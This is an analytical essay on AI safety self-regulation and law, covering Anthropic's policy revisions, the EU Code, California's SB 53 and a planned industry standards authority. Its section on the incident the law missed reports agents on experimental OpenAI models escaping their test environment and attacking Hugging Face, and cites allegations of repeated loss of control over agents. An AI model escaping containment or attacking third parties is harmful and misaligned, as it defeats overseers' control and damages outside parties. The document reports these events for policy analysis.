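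Political change can also make a company's promise harder to keep. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require the same safeguards of every company, which would have removed the disadvantage of acting first. When it dropped the pause, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Governments can also take up the issue again, as Trump did in September 2026, when he signed an accord with six AI companies after a series of incidents, twenty months after rescinding Biden's order.

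### Revision or retreat

Karnofsky objects to treating every looser policy as a broken promise. He always saw the 2023 policy as a first version, and says he would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as permanent. If companies lose credibility whenever they correct a mistake, they will write weaker policies from the start or keep rules that no longer help. He wants readers to judge each change on its merits.

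GovAI came to a similar view after an initially negative reaction. Its researchers thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the clause about rivals, or dropped it openly and explained why, and they preferred the last option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

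Critics replied that the pause was the point of the policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding, but notes that the policy always allowed revisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

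A company can openly announce that it is retreating from a commitment, so openness alone doesn't show whether a change is a revision or a retreat. It helps to ask whether new evidence about the rule prompted the change, whether the rule was about to become burdensome, and whether the new version could still force the company to do something it would rather not do. Anthropic's record contains some good test cases.

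In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. This was mostly a revision of the promise, although doubling a deadline after missing it invites suspicion. Anthropic explained that frequent testing was leaving too little time to improve the tests, and it published other shortcomings that outsiders would probably not have discovered. The new interval was still a deadline that it could miss.

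A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to defend. In the same month that it first applied its Level 3 security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with authorised access, from the attackers the standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model, which is plausible. But Karnofsky also wrote that protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, so the company had lowered the requirement to one it could meet.

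Version 3.0 includes both kinds of change. The risk reports are an improvement, since they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Independent reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. But the policy on pausing fails two of the tests. Anthropic changed it when its leaders expected the higher thresholds to matter soon, and the new version can force a delay only in the two rare situations described above. This change is a retreat, even if Karnofsky is right that a lone pause would have done little good.

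Later versions have not restored the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the two conditions do not cover. As with the passages on pausing that Stelling and colleagues criticised in other frameworks, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise.

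Anthropic's roadmap may be a better test. The company has promised to try not to lower its goals simply because it cannot meet them. By April 2026 it had met two, launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. Neither goal obviously conflicted with releasing a model, so how Anthropic handles one that does will be more informative.

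## Voluntary text taken into law

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, California law already required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January. The EU's AI Act had imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and New York's RAISE Act will add duties close to California's on 1 January 2027. Much of the text of these laws comes from the voluntary frameworks. The European and Californian versions differ most on the promise to stop, which companies found hardest to keep.

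### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them and respect copyright. If a model carries what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models above that threshold, from 12 developers, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

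The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns these duties into steps a company can follow. The European Commission convened the drafting but appointed independent experts to lead it. The chairs of the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

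Four working groups argued over successive drafts for nine months. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that comments taken up at that stage might still be left out of the final text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. It dropped key performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. Reports give the regulator more information but no agreed standard for judging it, which is close to the Brennan Center's complaint about the Munich election accord.

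The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has ten safety commitments, down from sixteen. The lower number does not prove that the text became weaker, since commitments can be merged. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in a statement published with the chapter. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the result to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

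Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. As with the labelling code, non-signatories have to prove compliance in some other way. Signing does not give immunity, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance under a clause reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

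The EU's AI code had 26 signatories at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later version of the Commission's list names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act still binds non-signatories if they offer covered models in the EU.

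### What the Commission can do to a company

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to fix a problem, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can also fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as under the labelling rules. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

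Staffing is a weak point. The Code's safety chairs wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### California and New York

California first considered a broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of AI experts. In July 2025 State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53's sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied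 them.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A large developer must:

- write, publish and comply with a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
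- publish a report on each new model no later than its release, with a summary of the risk assessments and of outside testers' involvement;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

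The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. That is 0.005% of annual sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, so the publicity of a case would probably matter more than the money.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version of March 2026 uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

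New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the state's law through a new office and can write detailed rules under it, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another bill. In California, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions in that state's law each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

### Three clauses on thresholds

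Meta's framework is a good comparison for the two legal texts because it includes both a threshold and a promise to stop. The wording below comes from METR's December 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (which reproduces the Code), and SB 53.

| | Meta's framework | EU Code, Measure 4.1 | SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold is | How far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario | "Systemic risk tiers" defined in terms of the model's capabilities | Thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
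| Who chooses the level | Meta | The company, with a written justification | The company |
| How precise it must be | Meta decides | Tiers must be "measurable" | No requirement |
| Levels above the present model | Moderate, high and critical levels | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Several tiers allowed but not required |
| What happens beyond it | Meta "will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | Under Measure 4.2, the company proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | Whatever the company's own framework promises |

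Under both legal texts, as under the voluntary ones, each company decides which abilities are dangerous, writes thresholds for them and links safeguards to the results. Neither legal text sets a common limit on, for example, how much help a model may give a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

The Code is stricter than most frameworks in several respects. A signatory must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, and estimate when it will build a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. Its security goal must cover insider threats, on which Anthropic had narrowed its own standard two months before the Code appeared.

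CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level of risk they accept, but argues that tiers fixed in advance keep them from adjusting it just before a release. But a signatory may update its framework as long as it records how and why, so a company that planned far enough ahead could still change a tier.

Measure 4.2 retains the promise to halt. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if its risks are acceptable. The specific steps that follow mostly concern the market, such as withholding, restricting or recalling a model, and none is a pause in training, but the general rule covers development. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it contains no exception for when a rival is careless. A company could try to write such an exception into its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify it to the AI Office.

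SB 53 has no equivalent. It requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but a company that finds them inadequate may still release the model if its framework allows that. Comparing the two texts on the nine elements that METR looked for in company frameworks shows where they differ.

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | EU Code | SB 53 |
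|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| A procedure for updates | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| When to run tests | 9 | Yes | In part |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | No |
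| Full capability testing | 7 | Yes | No |

California kept the elements that companies had adopted most widely and left out the ones on which they differed. The Code includes all nine elements, as only six of the twelve frameworks did.

SB 53 covers halting conditions indirectly, because it requires a developer to comply with its own framework. A company that promised to halt and then carried on would break the law. It could avoid this by changing the framework and publishing its reasons. Anthropic published long explanations when it narrowed its promise to pause, and the law gave California no ground to object to the new policy. A company that never promised to halt would not violate its framework by carrying on, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework modest. Karnofsky feared this incentive when he warned against treating every policy as permanent.

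Anthropic also signed the Code, so the general promise it removed from its own policy still applies to it through Measure 4.2. It is unclear whether the Commission would enforce that measure against a company that kept training while its rivals did the same.

### What companies changed

Most of the published documents are older than the legal duties. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks before Seoul, and the legislature recorded in SB 53 that major developers had already made them "an industry best practice". Companies can also meet the reporting duty through model cards, which many already published. The laws have not visibly added to METR's list of twelve frameworks. Mistral AI signed the Code but has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The Code requires public summaries only "as necessary", so any framework Mistral AI has given the AI Office could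 remain unpublished.

The dates suggest that the EU duties had some influence on companies that were behind. xAI published its overdue final framework 18 days after the duties began, and Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. However, xAI was also under public criticism over Grok 4, and Google DeepMind had revised its framework before. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Meta updated its framework on 14 July. This was four days after the Commission published a Code that Meta did not sign.

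Anthropic promised periodic public risk reports, which also cover some internal models, just after California's SB 53 began to require regular confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. The reports go further than those summaries, so the law may explain part of their schedule but not the decision to publish them.

The new duties improve on the promises most clearly in timing. The White House commitments set no deadline for documents like Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 requires the report on a covered model by the day of release, and the Code requires a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market.

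In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The complaint would have been much weaker a year earlier, when a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment but no fine under an AI safety law.

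### The incident the law missed

In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that this was not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's definition generally requires death, injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

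A breach like the one at Services Australia would probably fall outside the definition too. Even if it qualified, the report would go to an emergency office in California, and the 15 days would start only when the company discovered the incident. The office will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027 at the earliest, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many companies have filed.

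OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting legislators to "expand safeguards". OpenAI made the request after the attack, when it already faced pressure from the state, so it is weak evidence of how the company would behave without an attack or that pressure.

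California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

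The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by describing its monitoring and sealed test environments as adequate. If he wins, a company's public assurances about safety could carry legal risk even where no AI law covers the conduct. This would strengthen companies' existing voluntary commitments, but it might also lead them to promise less.

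The EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These are early steps, far short of ordering a provider to withdraw a model.

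### A testing ground or a ceiling

Supporters of voluntary forums can argue from this history that forums give lawmakers workable text by testing it first. Companies had used thresholds for almost two years before the Code had to define them, so its drafters could see which wording was too vague. Official texts have also shaped voluntary ones. In August 2025 METR (2025) published a sample framework that drew mainly on the Code and secondarily on its own survey of company policies, and by November an updated version also drew on SB 53. Newsom's decisions also fit the supporters' view, since he rejected the broader SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which was built around documents that companies were already writing.

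Critics can read the same record as evidence that companies set the limits of the law in advance. SB 53 contains what most frameworks already had and omits the costly parts. Andrews, who reported on the signing for IAPP, writes that New York legislators also scaled back their bill after pressure from the technology industry. Critics of the Commission can also cite Virkkunen's remark that the Code suited companies' needs.

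The EU's result is the best evidence against the ceiling as a general rule. The Code's drafters had the same voluntary frameworks as California's legislators, but they kept the halting rule and added to it. One likely reason is that the AI Act was already law when drafting began, so companies had to comply with it whether or not they signed the Code. In California and New York, companies could still lobby against the bill itself. They would have done so without any forum, but the published frameworks made it easier to settle on disclosure as the compromise.

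The voluntary texts therefore seem to have shaped the form of the law, while bargaining decided how much of it survived. The lack of a halting rule in California's law is still the best evidence that voluntary commitments set a ceiling on legislation, but it is hard to know whether the state would have enacted such a rule if no company had written a framework. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that doing so would have been difficult.

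Industry forums may become more influential. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs are an obvious source of such practices, so they could help define what a careful company does, even though nobody promised to follow them. The Code requires more, because its "state of the art" has to go beyond best practice, as METR (2025) notes in its updated template. Following a brief may therefore satisfy SB 53 but not the Code.

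## Sanctions among companies, and the planned standards authority

An industry body can fine companies only if its members or a government give it that power. The Frontier Model Forum has published no penalty for members that ignore its briefs. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might go further, because it is modeled on FINRA, which can put a brokerage firm out of business. Researchers have measured some of the results of self-regulation in other industries, both with and without penalties.

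### The chemical industry's programme

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned about half of the plant's operator. At the end of the decade the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. They accepted principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution and process safety. Members reported their own progress to the association, which relied mainly on pressure from fellow executives to get lagging members to comply.

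Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 article. They used the reports of toxic releases that US law had required many plants to file with the government every year since 1987, so their data did not depend on what members chose to reveal. From the reports up to 1996, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given industry would normally release. A plant that released 120 tonnes when similar plants released 100 was dirtier than its peers, even if a much larger factory nearby released more. They then compared members' progress with that of other firms.

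The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers already. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism. A firm gained a better reputation by joining and kept it whether or not it spent money on cleaner plants, because the association neither exposed nor punished firms that did little.

Nobody has comparable data on AI laboratories, and the Frontier Model Forum seems to select its members in the opposite way, since it admits firms that already have a safety record. The chemical study is a reason to suspect that membership can hide poor performance, but it doesn't show that the Forum's members are getting worse.

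Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later extended the data to 2001 and accounted for regulatory pressure that had pushed some firms into joining. In a 2013 article, they estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in a companion study, they found that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, cutting accidents by more than two-thirds.

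A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, companies in a forum without penalties are likely to cooperate best on problems that hurt them directly, such as jailbreaks and theft of their models, and worst on risks that mainly affect others.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003. Only one, a forestry scheme, had explicit sanctions, and its association had expelled members. Unlike Responsible Care, the scheme did not attract the dirtier firms. Penalties can therefore affect which firms join as well as how members behave. The chemical association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, but only after the period these pollution studies cover.

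### FINRA's powers

FINRA differs from the early Responsible Care programme in four respects:

- **Membership.** US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. A chemical company could leave its association and carry on making chemicals.
- **Fines.** FINRA can fine firms, suspend them or expel them, and can bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the company's revenue for the previous year, and ordered it to repay customers a further $13 million or so.
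- **Audits.** FINRA's staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony.
- **A government regulator above it.** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

These powers depend on one another, because a fine has little effect on a firm that can resign, and compulsory membership would be hard to justify if no public authority supervised the body that imposes the fines.

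FINRA is far from a proven success, however. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, complains that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it.

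FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones, which is a safeguard against that kind of bias. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from public priorities.

### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every commercial reactor operator in the country belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends weeks at a site, watches people work and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but announces them at a meeting of the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant hears its grade in front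 of the others.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. This improvement cannot all be credited to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Neither body prevented the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

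Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. Rees also stressed the regulator's background role. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's leaders a severe report, and the company's top two executives left early the next year.

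Insurance added a financial penalty, because the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with better grades. Peer review was therefore backed by a regulator that could close a plant, an insurer that could raise its costs and an audience of chief executives whose companies were at risk together.

Like nuclear operators, AI companies share a risk, since a disaster with one company's model could bring regulation on all of them. But AI companies compete directly, which matters more day to day. In the 1980s nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a manager from Ohio could teach a plant in Georgia how to run better without losing a customer. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth a great deal of money. Peer review of laboratories would therefore probably need inspectors who work for none of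 them.

### The planned authority

The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI goes back to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he called for an American standards body under federal oversight, modeled on FINRA. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that industry provide most of the money and that the board include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit frontier models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that companies could not train for them, and could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger justified one.

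Hassabis's competitors Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The companies had a practical reason to want a predictable process. In June export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request, as Claims Journal reported. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

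The White House's draft order for a regulator along these lines, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that recounts reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Industry would therefore convene the authority at a government's request, so who convened it is a poor guide to how independent it will be.

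On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies aimed to launch the body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and that it would operate without government oversight. By early December there was no public sign that it had launched.

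The working group had given the authority several functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the laboratories' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices;
- deciding who qualifies as an independent auditor.

The group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, already does some testing, but some members doubted that CAISI had the resources. The group also had not settled the membership rules. Stan reported that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

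The people under discussion to lead the planned standards authority included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the original idea of safety frameworks, were possible scientific advisers. The Information's sources said the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

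### For and against

A standards authority could write the precise requirements that the voluntary texts lack, such as how many qualified firms must test a model, how long they have to test it, and how soon a company must tell the victim of an incident. It could also define who counts as a qualified auditor, which the White House accord of September 2026 leaves open.

Speed is another argument in its favour. Congress had passed no comparable law and the executive order had stalled, so without it there may be no common standard in 2027. Kahn, who doubts that FINRA is the right model, concedes that it may be the closest thing available under the current administration.

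Some people in the technology industry fear that cooperation among the largest laboratories will push out smaller rivals, and Gomez of Cohere has accused those laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to eNCA. If a round of tests costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends a quarter. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which answers much of this objection if the benchmarks that define the frontier are fair. But under the reported plan, the companies that have already qualified would choose the people who set those benchmarks.

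李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This eases the fear that the authority would create a barrier to entry, but it leaves a gap in coverage. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because it worried about careless rivals, and an authority that covered only its three founders would not remove that worry.

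Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and for independent audits. The experts at the Council on Foreign Relations compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that only neutral funders pay for writing the standards, while industry pays for shared testing equipment. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said, more cynically, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern.

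Competition law gives the companies a reason to want government supervision. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Dallas broker without giving him a hearing. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix commission rates because the SEC had the power to supervise them. An agreement among three rivals to delay their products, or to shut out a developer that failed a test, would be legally much safer with similar supervision. Without it, the authority's lawyers will probably steer it towards standards and certificates and away from the penalties that Responsible Care lacked.

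| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | FINRA | Standards authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of a trade association | Every commercial operator | Nearly every brokerage firm, by law | Three founders; the rest undecided |
| Who inspects | Members reported on themselves | Its own teams, with staff from other plants | Its own examiners | Outside testers and auditors; its own role undecided |
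| Penalty | Peer pressure | Low grades, higher insurance costs | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Who stands behind it | Nobody | Nuclear regulator and insurer | SEC | Nobody |

The last column could change without a new federal law. California already requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so if a company committed in its framework to meeting the authority's standards, the state could penalise it for falling short, at least until it amended the framework. Insurers could also demand certification, as the nuclear insurer does, although they would first need a way to price the risk of an AI accident.

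### Limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more ambitious agreement in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. This resembles the halting rule in the safety frameworks, except that every laboratory would stop at the same point.

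A common limit needs a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. For each word or part of a word in a test passage, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

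loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that no laboratory goes below until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which laboratories rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

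If two laboratories agree not to go below a perplexity of 8, one could stop at 8.1 and spend its spare computing power on reinforcement learning. Its model would stay within the limit but could still become far better than its rival's at programming, the skill most useful for building the next model. This objection is strong if perplexity is the only measure but weaker if it is one of several, and Kaplan himself notes that Pachocki's proposal combined loss with other measurements.

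Even with a perfect measure, someone would still have to decide who must take part and who checks the numbers. Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, relies on individual laboratories voluntarily adopting the limits and committing not to cross them, though it has a better measure than most voluntary commitments. A company outside the agreement could carry on, so Karnofsky's doubts about a pact among laboratories fully apply.

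Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI itself performs. This is closer to a FINRA examination than anything the Frontier Model Forum does, although Anthropic's evaluators, unlike FINRA's examiners, need the company's invitation.

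### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

The G20 includes China as well as the United States, so a compact there could cover developers that the G7's Hiroshima Process and an American standards authority might not. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and members adopt them by consensus. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", which makes a demanding text unlikely.

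Governments can make participation compulsory and penalise companies that refuse, which the laboratories cannot do to one another. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. If the compact goes ahead in that order, Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require of any AI company.
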